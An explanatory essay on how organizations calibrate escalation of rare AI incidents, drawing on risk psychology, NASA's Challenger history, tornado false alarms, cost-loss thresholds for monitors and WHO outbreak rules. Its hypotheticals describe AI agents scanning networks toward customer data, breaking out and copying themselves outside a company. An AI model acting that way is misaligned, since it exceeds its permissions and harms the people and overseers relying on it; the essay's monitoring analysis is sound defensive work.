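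Wulff and colleagues examined trials where the frequency people had seen was within a tenth of the true probability. The description-experience gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such trials to compare. But Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the gap reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. The evidence is also mixed on whether people give too much weight to the outcomes they saw last, which would lead them to give rare outcomes too little. Hertwig and colleagues found this recency effect, but Wulff and colleagues counted ten studies that found it, nine that did not and two that found the opposite.

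This dispute matters less for an organization with a clean record, because the dispute is about people who have experienced the rare outcome roughly as often as its odds imply. The organization has never experienced it, and sampling error alone is enough to make people in that position underweight the risk. The rule of three corrects for part of this error.

The laboratory problems differ from AI incidents in two ways. Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and serious incidents are presumably much rarer. The students who sampled the options also knew nothing about them beforehand, while people who work with AI have usually read about what could go wrong.

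### Hazards people know from descriptions

Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience "two powerful but imperfect teachers of risk". Within a single AI developer, engineers who have watched hundreds of harmless test campaigns may rely on experience, while policy staff who mainly read about dangerous agents may rely on description. If the experiments carry over, the policy staff will want to escalate more often than the engineers. The engineers know more about the systems, but that doesn't make their sense of the risk more accurate if none of them has seen a serious incident.

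People who know a hazard only from a description do not all overreact to it. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, a 2012 paper on the role of worry, reports that many people would pay nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more. Making the vague probability 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what people would pay. The amount depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

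An organization with inexperienced staff could be badly calibrated even if its average response looked reasonable. Suppose half its engineers would ignore an unexplained network scan and the other half would shut down every test. The response would depend on who was on call, and neither group would react differently to a scan that was a thousand times more likely to be dangerous.

### How near misses reassure people

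Suppose the head of security had let the scanning agent run, and it had finished its task just before reaching the server with the customer records. Colleagues would probably judge her decision more kindly than if the agent had reached the server, even though the decision was equally risky in both cases. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied this tendency by asking students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

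In further studies, people who had information about a near miss chose riskier options than people who had none. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The effect is therefore hard to detect by asking staff for probabilities. An engineer may still estimate a 1 in 50 chance that a precursor turns serious but feel less need to act on the next one.

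A harmless outcome justifies a little reassurance. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 1 in 10 or 1 in 500 of its precursors would turn serious, which gives an average of 5.1%. After one precursor ends harmlessly, Bayes' rule lowers this average to about 4.8%. But the event also shows that agents can get partway to a serious incident. If the developer had thought this nearly impossible, its estimate of the overall risk should rise.

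Whether a near miss reassures or alarms people depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions. The pattern held for people with different levels of real expertise.

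In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. She thinks near misses mainly change how people picture an event's consequences, rather than how likely they think it is. The reviewers of the network scan could truthfully write either "the agent did not access any customer data" or "the agent had found a badly protected server full of customer data". If Dillon is right, readers of the first version will be less careful next time, even if both versions give the same probability.

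Some evidence also suggests that near losses do not generally reassure people. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people trade insurance against a loss decided by a roulette wheel. An uninsured player lost 18 units of experimental money if the wheel stopped on one particular field out of 18, and a near loss was a spin that stopped right beside that field. Near losses made no significant difference when participants priced the insurance individually. When participants traded with one another, buyers were slightly more cautious after a near loss, offering about a quarter of a unit more, compared with an average bid of about 2.2 units across the experiment.

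The two sets of experiments differ in ways that may explain the results. The roulette players knew the exact odds, so a near loss gave them no new information. They also had real money at stake, whereas Dillon and Tinsley used hypothetical scenarios. An AI developer has real stakes but does not know the odds, so neither set of experiments matches its position. The market result suggests that a company might also respond to a near miss because it expects customers, competitors or regulators to respond.

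Real evacuations also suggest that people are not always so easily reassured. In 1996, some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that this false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate for Hurricane Fran later that year.

### How organizations interpret rare events

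*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, a 1991 essay by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes how organizations can draw opposite lessons from the same event. When two aircraft nearly collide, an airline can conclude that flying is more dangerous than it thought or that its safeguards work. The essay suggests that organizations with little history should study each event in more detail and from several points of view, and should also learn from near misses and imagined events.

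This gives an organization more material to learn from, but people with different beliefs can still draw different lessons from it. A company that thinks of its agents as ordinary software may treat a scan as a bug, while one founded to prevent AI disasters may see it as the start of a disaster. Starbuck (2009), in *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, argues that the content and strength of prior beliefs matter most. People who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn. People also notice what is peculiar about a rare event, which makes it easy to dismiss as a one-off. Starbuck lists both wishful thinking and cautious action as reactions to uncertainty, so his account does not imply that inexperienced organizations always do too little.

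*Experiencing the Improbable* distinguishes between defining rare events as probabilities, usually calculated from how often they happen, and defining them as unique occasions for making sense of what an organization is doing. Counting precursors belongs to the first approach, and the essay by March and his colleagues belongs mostly to the second. An organization needs both approaches because it needs rates to know how common break-outs are and detailed accounts to understand why a particular one happened.

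Organizations can learn a lot from a single event. In 2003, the roof of the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Museum's roundhouse collapsed onto the collection during a snowstorm. According to *Learning Through Rare Events*, the collapse exposed weaknesses but also showed the staff what they were capable of, and they used the opportunity to make the museum more of an attraction. The case shows that one event can change an organization, but it is weaker evidence about calibration because the study focused mainly on how the museum's identity changed, rather than on whether its staff became better at judging risks.

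### Why NASA came to accept damaged seals

An organization may have seen many warning signs of a kind of disaster it has never experienced. NASA was in this position before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Concerns about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, went back to the late 1970s. Engineers investigated each problem and fixed it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

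The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People gradually come to accept departures from their own standards because nothing terrible follows. This can happen without anyone breaking the rules. According to the magazine Astronomy, NASA's managers followed every prescribed procedure, and its employees were overconfident because they had never experienced a death in flight.

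Vaughan's *System Effects* gives another reason why the damage did not alarm people. NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle, but it was still experimental, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Since anomalies were normal, staff did not see worn O-rings as a sign of danger. They viewed the foam that came off during launches the same way before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. AI developers have a similar difficulty. Their models change often and do many strange things that turn out to be harmless, so an alarming event may not stand out.

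A threshold can drift in the same way without anyone deciding to relax it. Suppose a developer sets an alarm to go off when unexplained connection attempts reach twice the previous quarter's average. If attempts increase by 20% each quarter, the alarm never goes off, even though the number is almost nine times as high after three years. Staff would notice the increase only if they compared the current number with the level they originally considered acceptable.

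Vaughan's evidence comes from NASA, which had disasters, so it does not show how often accepting anomalies leads to one. Some organizations probably accept anomalies that are harmless. But NASA's case shows that an organization can misread a run of lucky outcomes despite its expertise, investigations and formal procedures.

### The swing after a first disaster

Experiencing a disaster can quickly raise people's concern, but the effect may not last. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) studied how floods affected purchases of flood insurance in the United States. Premiums do not depend on whether a home has flooded, so Gallagher could use changes in the number of policies to infer changes in how people saw the risk.

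Between 1990 and 2007, the number of flood insurance policies per person in flooded communities rose by 8% in the year of a flood and peaked the following year at 9% above its level in the year before the flood. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. If another flood came, the number rose and fell in the same way.

The increase was small, but still large given how little one more flood adds to the decades of flood records that most communities have. When Gallagher simulated residents who took 50 years of floods into account, he could not reproduce the pattern. He got a better fit from models in which people forget earlier floods or never learn about those that happened before they moved in. Insurance fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but he found no significant difference between counties with many new arrivals each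 year and counties with few, so the role of newcomers remains uncertain.

It is less clear that the new buyers overreacted. Gallagher notes that researchers sometimes interpret the same jump as a sign that people underreacted before the disaster. The prevailing view is that too few Americans have flood insurance, so the extra policies may have partly corrected an earlier mistake. Similarly, a developer that doubles its escalations after its first serious incident may be overreacting, or it may have been escalating too little before.

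Other results do suggest that people respond without much regard to relevance. Purchases also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. This increase was about a third as large, lasted six years, and was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories. In flooded communities, purchases rose by about as much after floods that cost little as after expensive ones. If AI developers behave like these homeowners, a widely reported break-in at one company will make others more cautious even if their own systems are very different.

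Companies show a similar swing. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that serious errors push firms toward safety and away from goals such as efficiency and innovation, and that firms later drift back. This is more direct evidence about organizations than the insurance study. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists staff turnover, reorganizations, new leaders and complacency during long periods without incidents among the reasons for forgetting. Gallagher's idea about newcomers would apply to a fast-growing AI company, where many employees may have joined after the last serious incident.

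### A prediction for AI incidents

Most of these experiments tested individuals, but organizations usually respond to incidents in groups. Dillon says researchers still need to study what happens when some members of a group have had a reassuring near miss and others an alarming one. Organizations can also pool records, calculate upper bounds and write down criteria before an alert arrives, which the students in the button experiments could not do. But the NASA staff in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment judged near misses much as students did, so experienced employees may not correct the error.

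The evidence therefore tentatively suggests that an organization that has never had a serious AI incident will tend to do too little about precursors. Its staff will probably find a separate harmless explanation for each one, rate its severity too low and escalate it late. Organizations whose staff know about AI risks mainly from reading may be an exception, and responses there will probably vary more from person to person.

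Just after its first serious incident, the organization will escalate similar events faster and give them higher severity levels. It may overreact, especially to events that resemble the incident only on the surface. Overreaction is less certain than increased caution, because the insurance study shows a clear increase in caution but not that the new level was too high. If nothing else serious happens, the extra caution should fade over several years, or sooner if many of the staff leave.

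To check this prediction, reviewers would have to sample events from before and after an incident, hide the dates and outcomes, and grade each event using only the evidence staff had at the time. Counting escalations in each period will not be enough. The prediction is wrong if the organization's original grades were already about right before the incident. If they were too low before and about right afterwards, the organization learned from the incident without overreacting. National responses to COVID-19 allow a rougher comparison, because only some countries had recent experience of a similar epidemic.

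## Where to set the threshold for escalation

If staff are likely to rate precursors too low, an organization can choose its threshold before an alert arrives, when nobody is tired or hoping for a harmless explanation. The standard method is to compare the expected harm from a false alarm with the expected harm from a missed incident. Doctors and weather forecasters use the same method.

### The cost of each error

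Suppose an event has a probability p of being serious. If the organization escalates and the event is harmless, it loses C, the cost of a needless escalation. If it carries on and the event is serious, it loses L, the loss that escalation would have prevented, minus what escalating would have cost. The expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − p)C and the expected cost of a miss is pL. Escalating is therefore the better choice when

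pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

Forecasters usually write the threshold as the cost of protection divided by the whole loss. This is the same as C/(C + L), because the whole loss equals C + L. In Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, for example, a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss is worth taking when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. The medical version, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) review in *The threshold model revisited*, replaces C with the harm of treating a healthy patient and L with the benefit of treating a sick one.

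The rule assumes that losing $20 million is 100 times as bad as losing $200,000. A company that would go bankrupt from a $20 million loss should escalate at a lower probability than the rule gives. Many people are cautious in this way even with small sums. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026), Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee let 207 people pay $5 to avoid a possible $20 loss. The rule gives a threshold of 25%, but 29% of the participants started paying when the chance of loss was between 5% and 15%.

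### A 1% threshold and a good monitor

Suppose that pausing all agent tests for a day costs an AI developer $200,000 and prevents a $20 million loss if the event that prompted the pause is serious. The expected savings exceed the cost when the probability that the event is serious is above about 1%, so that is the threshold for pausing.

The developer has a monitor that catches 95% of serious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Whether the developer should pause after an alert depends on how common serious events are. If 1 event in 10,000 is serious, then 10,000 events produce on average 0.95 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so an alert has a 0.94% chance of being real, which is just below the threshold. Pausing for every alert over those 10,000 events would cost about $20 million in false alarms and prevent about $19 million in losses.

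| Base rate of serious events | Chance that an alert is real | Worth a $200,000 pause? | Worth a $100,000 pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | No, narrowly | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | No | No |

The developer should pause if the base rate is above about 1 in 9,500. No clean record, however long, could show that the rate is that high. A clean record could put the upper bound on the rate below 1 in 9,500, but by the rule of three, this would take about 28,500 events without a serious one.

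Halving the cost of a pause to $100,000 lowers the threshold to 0.5%, which reverses the decision in the middle row. The break-even base rate falls to about 1 in 19,000. The developer still doesn't know the base rate, but pausing is now correct across a wider range of possible rates.

Improving the monitor also helps, mainly by reducing false alarms. If the monitor caught every serious event instead of 95%, an alert in the middle row would have a 0.99% chance of being real, which only just reaches the original threshold. If it instead flagged half as many harmless events, the chance would be 1.9%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects computer intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well such software can perform.

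Buyers may underestimate how much false alarms reduce a monitor's value when incidents are rare. Ugarov and colleagues also asked participants what they would pay for warning signals of different quality. When the bad outcome was unlikely, people paid about 61 cents too much for signals that gave false alarms but never missed. The researchers think participants did not distinguish between false alarms and misses. A developer that chooses a monitor by its detection rate alone would make a similar mistake.

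### How strong the evidence has to be

Signal detection theory, which describes how to decide whether a noisy signal means anything, expresses the same rule in terms of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the event is serious than if it is harmless. For the monitor's alert, it is 95%/1%, or 95. With a base rate of r, the developer should escalate when

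likelihood ratio > (C/L) × (1 − r)/r

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio required for escalation is about 100, so an alert with a ratio of 95 falls slightly short. The required ratio drops to 10 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and rises to 1,000 at 1 in 100,000.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates signal detection theory with a commuter who looks at the sky before deciding whether to bike or drive to work. The sky can be many shades of gray, and she has to choose how dark it must be before she drives. Similarly, most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which it triggers an alert.

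The alerts in the example have an average likelihood ratio of 95, but those just above the cutoff are much weaker evidence than those far above it. If the scores of harmless and serious events follow two bell curves of equal width, an event at the cutoff has a ratio of only about 4. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer should raise the cutoff until an event at the cutoff has a ratio of 100. The monitor would then catch about 80% of serious events and flag only 0.08% of harmless ones. Per 10,000 events, the developer would spend about $1.7 million on false alarms and prevent about $16 million of loss. At the old cutoff, these amounts were nearly equal.

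An organization without incidents also has to assume the numbers behind this gain. The best cutoff would catch 92% of serious events if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, but 60% if it is 1 in 100,000. The developer has never seen the scores of real serious events, so even the original 95% must come from staged attacks or drills.

### Acting without a base rate

An organization can make its decision depend less on the base rate by starting with a step that is cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose the developer can cut an agent's network access for an hour. This costs $5,000 if the event is harmless and prevents $10 million of loss if it is serious, half of what a full pause would prevent. The threshold for this step is 0.05%, so it is worth taking after an alert in all three rows of the table.

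The cheap step also raises the threshold for the full pause, because the pause's extra benefit now has to justify its extra cost. The pause costs $195,000 more and prevents another $10 million in losses, so its threshold is 1.9%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer would pause all tests, and at the two lower rates it would only cut network access. If it has misjudged the base rate by a factor of ten, the mistake will be less expensive than if its only options were a full pause or nothing.

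These thresholds can define severity levels, with a stronger response at each higher level. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) similarly derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Between the two she orders the test, and above the upper one she treats without testing.

A second signal can serve as the test. Suppose another monitor catches 80% of serious events and flags 5% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 16. If the two monitors' errors are independent, their ratios multiply to 1,520. An event that both flag then has a 1.5% chance of being serious even at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, so the original $200,000 pause is worthwhile in every row. This result depends on independence. If both monitors read the same log and the second flags half of the first one's false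 alarms, the second monitor's ratio drops to 1.6 and it adds almost nothing. A person who checks the machine that the agent contacted would probably be a better second signal than another model reading the same transcript.

A real incident can get worse while an organization investigates the alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on how long to wait. Suppose each hour of delay in responding to a serious incident adds $2 million in damage. If an alert has a 0.94% chance of being real, an hour's investigation adds about $19,000 in expected damage. A conclusive answer would save about $190,000, roughly the expected cost of either pausing or carrying on without knowing. Another hour of investigation is therefore worthwhile only if it has at least a 10% chance of establishing whether the incident is real.

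An engineer will struggle to estimate that chance in the middle of an investigation, so an organization can set a time limit in advance. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, described in a later section, is also time-based. The organization must also decide what to do if the alert is still unexplained when the limit passes. Escalating by default is often right because an alert that a competent investigation can't explain is more likely to be real. Suppose engineers can explain 90% of false alarms within the limit, but also wrongly explain away 10% of real ones. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alert is real rises from 0.94% before the investigation to 7.9% if it remains unexplained, which is well above the threshold for a pause.

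The default depends on how well engineers investigate. If they can explain just 20% of false alarms in the time allowed, an unexplained alert is hardly more suspicious than a new one, and the developer would pause for most alerts. Improving its logs would help more than changing the default. An engineer who accepts any plausible explanation creates the opposite problem, because she will close real incidents before the time limit. Google restarted its release after a known bug explained only some of the speakers' traffic.

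### Whether people stop listening

Low thresholds produce many false alarms, and staff may start ignoring them. Before the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers, someone had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m. Ugarov and colleagues note that this may have added to the death toll.

Tornado warnings are the best-studied case, and about three quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties across the country from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, with other factors held constant. The study did not observe whether anyone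 ignored a warning, so it provides only indirect evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed residents within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done, and compared the answers with the share of false alarms in each county. For every ten percentage points that this share rose, the odds that a resident took any protective action fell by about 18%. But residents had little idea what the share was. Nearly two thirds rated false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although most areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. It is hard to see how people would lose trust because of false alarms they don't notice. Some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

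A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed over 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and did not find the effect. Neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice when they are wrong. After a false alarm, participants mostly reported relief and gratitude. The average participant lived in a county where 87% or 88% of warnings were false, so the survey may have included too few people with reliable warnings to reveal a difference.

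An experiment avoids the problem that counties differ in many ways. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2023), Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel gave 2,000 UK residents forecasts for ten imaginary seasons and asked how much of a 500-point budget they would pay for protection against extreme weather. One group received false alarms in about half of the first nine seasons, compared with one in eight for the control group. When a warning came in the tenth season, the group with more false alarms offered 305 points on average and the control group offered 330.

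That reduction is real but small, and it persisted, since false alarms in the first three seasons had about as much effect as those in the last three. The probability stated in the forecast mattered more than the history of false alarms. People who had experienced many misses offered more than the control group, both with and without a warning, so misses did not make people give up on the warnings in this experiment.

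People also seem to tolerate an isolated false alarm. On October 26, 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted over a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) surveyed 1,043 people and found that most were still willing to follow the system's guidance. Respondents were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, so tolerance may depend on how threatening people find the hazard.

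The US National Weather Service has tried to issue fewer false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the service blamed false alarms for some of the harm in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011. According to Lim and colleagues, the share of tornado warnings that are false alarms has fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes that forecasters detect and the time people have to react. Whether this has saved lives depends on how strong the cry-wolf effect is. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) notes that agencies may also have to consider how people react when they think they should have been warned but were not.

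The problem is probably worse for an engineer on call than for people who receive tornado warnings. The counties in Lim and colleagues' survey averaged about 13 warnings in five years, and some engineers get that many alerts in a night. Residents also lose little by sheltering for half an hour, while an engineer has to stop other work.

An organization can include the effect in C. Suppose each needless pause makes staff one percentage point less likely to act on the next serious event, and there is a 10% chance that such an event occurs before their trust recovers. With $20 million at stake, this adds 0.01 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $20,000, to the cost of a pause and raises the threshold from 0.99% to 1.09%. An effect ten times as strong would add $200,000, doubling the original cost and raising the threshold to about 2%. The evidence on tornadoes supports a small correction, but a developer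 should measure the effect on its own staff by tracking how quickly they respond after a run of false alarms.

An organization can also reduce the effect of false alarms by explaining them. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be open about their false alarms, but adds that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time. At a threshold of 1%, about 99 out of 100 borderline escalations will be false alarms. Staff who know this in advance are less likely to conclude that the system is broken. The experiment with seasonal forecasts suggests that stating the probability in each alert would also help.

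### When the possible loss is enormous

Some people worry about AI incidents that would cost far more than $20 million. If a pause could prevent a $100 billion catastrophe, the threshold would be 1 in 500,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an event that the monitor has passed as harmless still has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being serious, which is above that threshold. The developer would therefore have to pause for every event, flagged or not.

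Part of this problem comes from combining the probability of one outcome with the loss from another. The 1 in 10,000 is the chance of a serious event, and most serious events are not catastrophes. If 1 serious event in 10,000 would become a $100 billion catastrophe without a pause, that possibility adds $10 million to the average loss. L rises from $20 million to $30 million and the threshold falls to 0.66%. That is low enough to justify pausing for an alert in the middle row of the table, but not for every event. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against the related mistake of counting an outcome, such as a new blood clot, in both the probability of disease and the harm from it.

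L also counts only the loss that escalation would prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of a disease by the treatment's efficacy, so a treatment that doesn't work is never worth its side effects. If an agent has already copied itself to computers outside the company, pausing the company's tests may prevent little of the loss. A pause that prevents 1% of a $100 billion loss has an L of $1 billion.

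These corrections don't always solve the problem. If 1 in 100 serious events would become a catastrophe, L exceeds $1 billion and the threshold falls to about 0.02%, so every alert in the table justifies a full pause. An organization with no incident history has even less evidence about this fraction than about the base rate.

But false alarms can also contribute to catastrophes, for example when the response team is busy with one and misses a real incident. Let q be the chance that a false alarm leads to a loss as large as the one the escalation was meant to prevent. The expected loss from a false alarm is then C + qL instead of C, and as L grows, the threshold approaches q/(1 + q) instead of zero. If q is 1 in 1,000, the threshold never falls below about 0.1%, however large L is. A developer can lower q by training a second response team, which would let the developer escalate more often.

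If ordinary events still exceed the threshold after all this, the developer has a reason not to run the agent in that environment. The rule is for choosing between escalating and continuing the test, not for deciding whether the test should run at all. Raising the threshold to limit alerts would leave the danger unchanged. Disconnecting the test environment from the internal network would reduce both the loss a scan could lead to and the need to wake anyone.

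## Epidemics: emergency declarations and the effect of past outbreaks

The International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty that binds nearly all countries, set a written threshold for reporting outbreaks, including those of new diseases. A government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, about any outbreak that might endanger other countries. An earlier version covered only three diseases. Governments replaced it in 2005, after SARS, a severe lung disease, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003.

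Annex 2 of the treaty explains how to decide. As Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007) describe in *Global Public Health Security*, officials ask four questions about an event:

1. Is its public health impact serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

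If at least two answers are yes, the government has to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype requires notification regardless of the answers, and some rules for AI incidents use a similar list. Applying such a list takes almost no judgment, but the list can include only dangers that somebody has already experienced or imagined. The questions cover everything else, but answering them depends on officials' judgment.

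WHO's director-general decides whether a notified event is a "public health emergency of international concern". *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) quotes the legal definition: an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The director-general consults the affected government and asks a committee of outside experts for its views. WHO's resulting recommendations to governments expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, so someone has to review the evidence again.

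WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in most of those states on September 19, 2025. Burci (2026) writes in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* that the United States started the amendment process but later rejected the amendments. South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, notes that the amendments give WHO no new powers.

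The amended text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), keeps the four questions but now requires officials to apply them to any cluster of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, as COVID-19 was in December 2019. A government that knows too little to answer the questions "should" now consult WHO, rather than "may". The amendments also added a higher grade, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so, and that needs a rapid international response. Because high risk is enough, the director-general can declare a pandemic emergency before most of the harm has happened.

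### Ten invented outbreaks

A written rule improves calibration only if different people apply it to the same event in roughly the same way. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested for this consistency in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* by sending descriptions of ten invented events to the national offices that handle notifications. Officials from 142 countries answered the four questions for each event and decided whether the treaty required a notification. Seven experts did the same, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the experts gave it.

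Of the ten events, the experts thought five required notification and four did not. A median of 82% of officials agreed with them on the first five, but only 51% agreed on the other four, about what chance would produce. The typical official correctly identified four of the five events that required notification and two of the four that did not. The experts could not settle whether the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, required notification, but 78% of officials would have reported it.

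If one in ten events needed notification, an official of typical accuracy who assessed 100 events would correctly notify WHO of eight, miss two and raise 45 false alarms. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* also found that the rule catches most important events but flags many others, and recommended accepting the false alarms while WHO receives few notifications. That is reasonable, because missing an epidemic does more harm than sending an unnecessary notification.

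Officials agreed when the answer was obvious, such as whether heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious. They disagreed about terms that the treaty leaves open to interpretation. Five of the ten judgments that split them most evenly concerned the "significant risk" of international spread. Another difficult case was a bacterium that no antibiotic could kill. Most officials considered it serious, so the decision depended on whether it was also unusual or unexpected. Haustein and colleagues remark that one could "somewhat cynically" call rising resistance expected. NASA similarly came to see damage to the shuttle's seals as expected.

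Almost two thirds of officials broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, even though they had answered the questions themselves, and this affected 15% of all decisions. Mostly they answered yes to two questions and then decided not to notify. These departures helped. If every official had followed the rule strictly, the typical official would have dismissed only one of the four harmless events instead of two, and would not have caught significantly more of the serious ones. Officials seem to have used the questions as a prompt and then corrected for their breadth. That worked in the study, but someone under pressure could explain away a real outbreak in the same way.

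Officials who used Annex 2 more frequently tended to agree more with the experts, but about half used it less than once a month and 18% had not used it in the past year. Frequency of use and national income together explained only 15% of the differences between officials. Better-run offices may also both use Annex 2 more and judge events better, which could explain the association.

The survey tested judgment on hypothetical events, where a notification has no consequences. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found these offices were "not yet a major source of early information" about real events. They suspect the causes are poor surveillance and political or economic worries rather than the rule itself. In a later study, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13% of respondents said they had never notified WHO of a potential emergency.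 Only 5% admitted deciding against a notification, and one of them gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

### Four decisions and what officials knew

In February 1976, an army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, an influenza that normally infects pigs. Laboratories confirmed about a dozen more cases on the base, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected several hundred recruits. Scientists thought it was related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Nobody had found it spreading anywhere else. On March 24, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American. No pandemic followed, and the government stopped the campaign in December, after more than 40 million vaccinations, because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

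Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign for the US government in 1978. They reported that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%. Even 2% probably justified making the vaccine, since production takes months and a pandemic might have killed many thousands. But officials decided in a single step to make the vaccine and give it to everyone, when they could have stockpiled it and waited for a case outside Fort Dix. They also hadn't agreed on what evidence would make them stop, so the campaign went ahead in October even though months of surveillance had found no spread.

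**Influenza, 2009.** When WHO declared its first international emergency on April 25, Mexico had reported more than 800 cases of suspicious pneumonia and about 60 deaths. Laboratories had confirmed a new influenza virus in 18 of the Mexican patients and in a few people in the United States. The declaration was easy to defend because people knew so little about the virus. On June 11, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, WHO raised a separate pandemic alert to its highest phase.

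Most patients recovered without treatment, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. Part of the problem was that WHO's phases measured how far the virus had spread but not how sick it made people. WHO had applied its definition correctly but still gave many people the wrong idea of the danger. The virus did kill many people. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated that it had killed around 284,000 people in its first year.

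WHO learned of an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014. By June the disease had spread to three countries, and the aid organization Médecins Sans Frontières called it out of control. WHO declared an emergency on August 8, when governments had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. An independent panel concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. Spread across borders and a serious impact were both evident weeks before the declaration, which makes this the clearest failure of the four.

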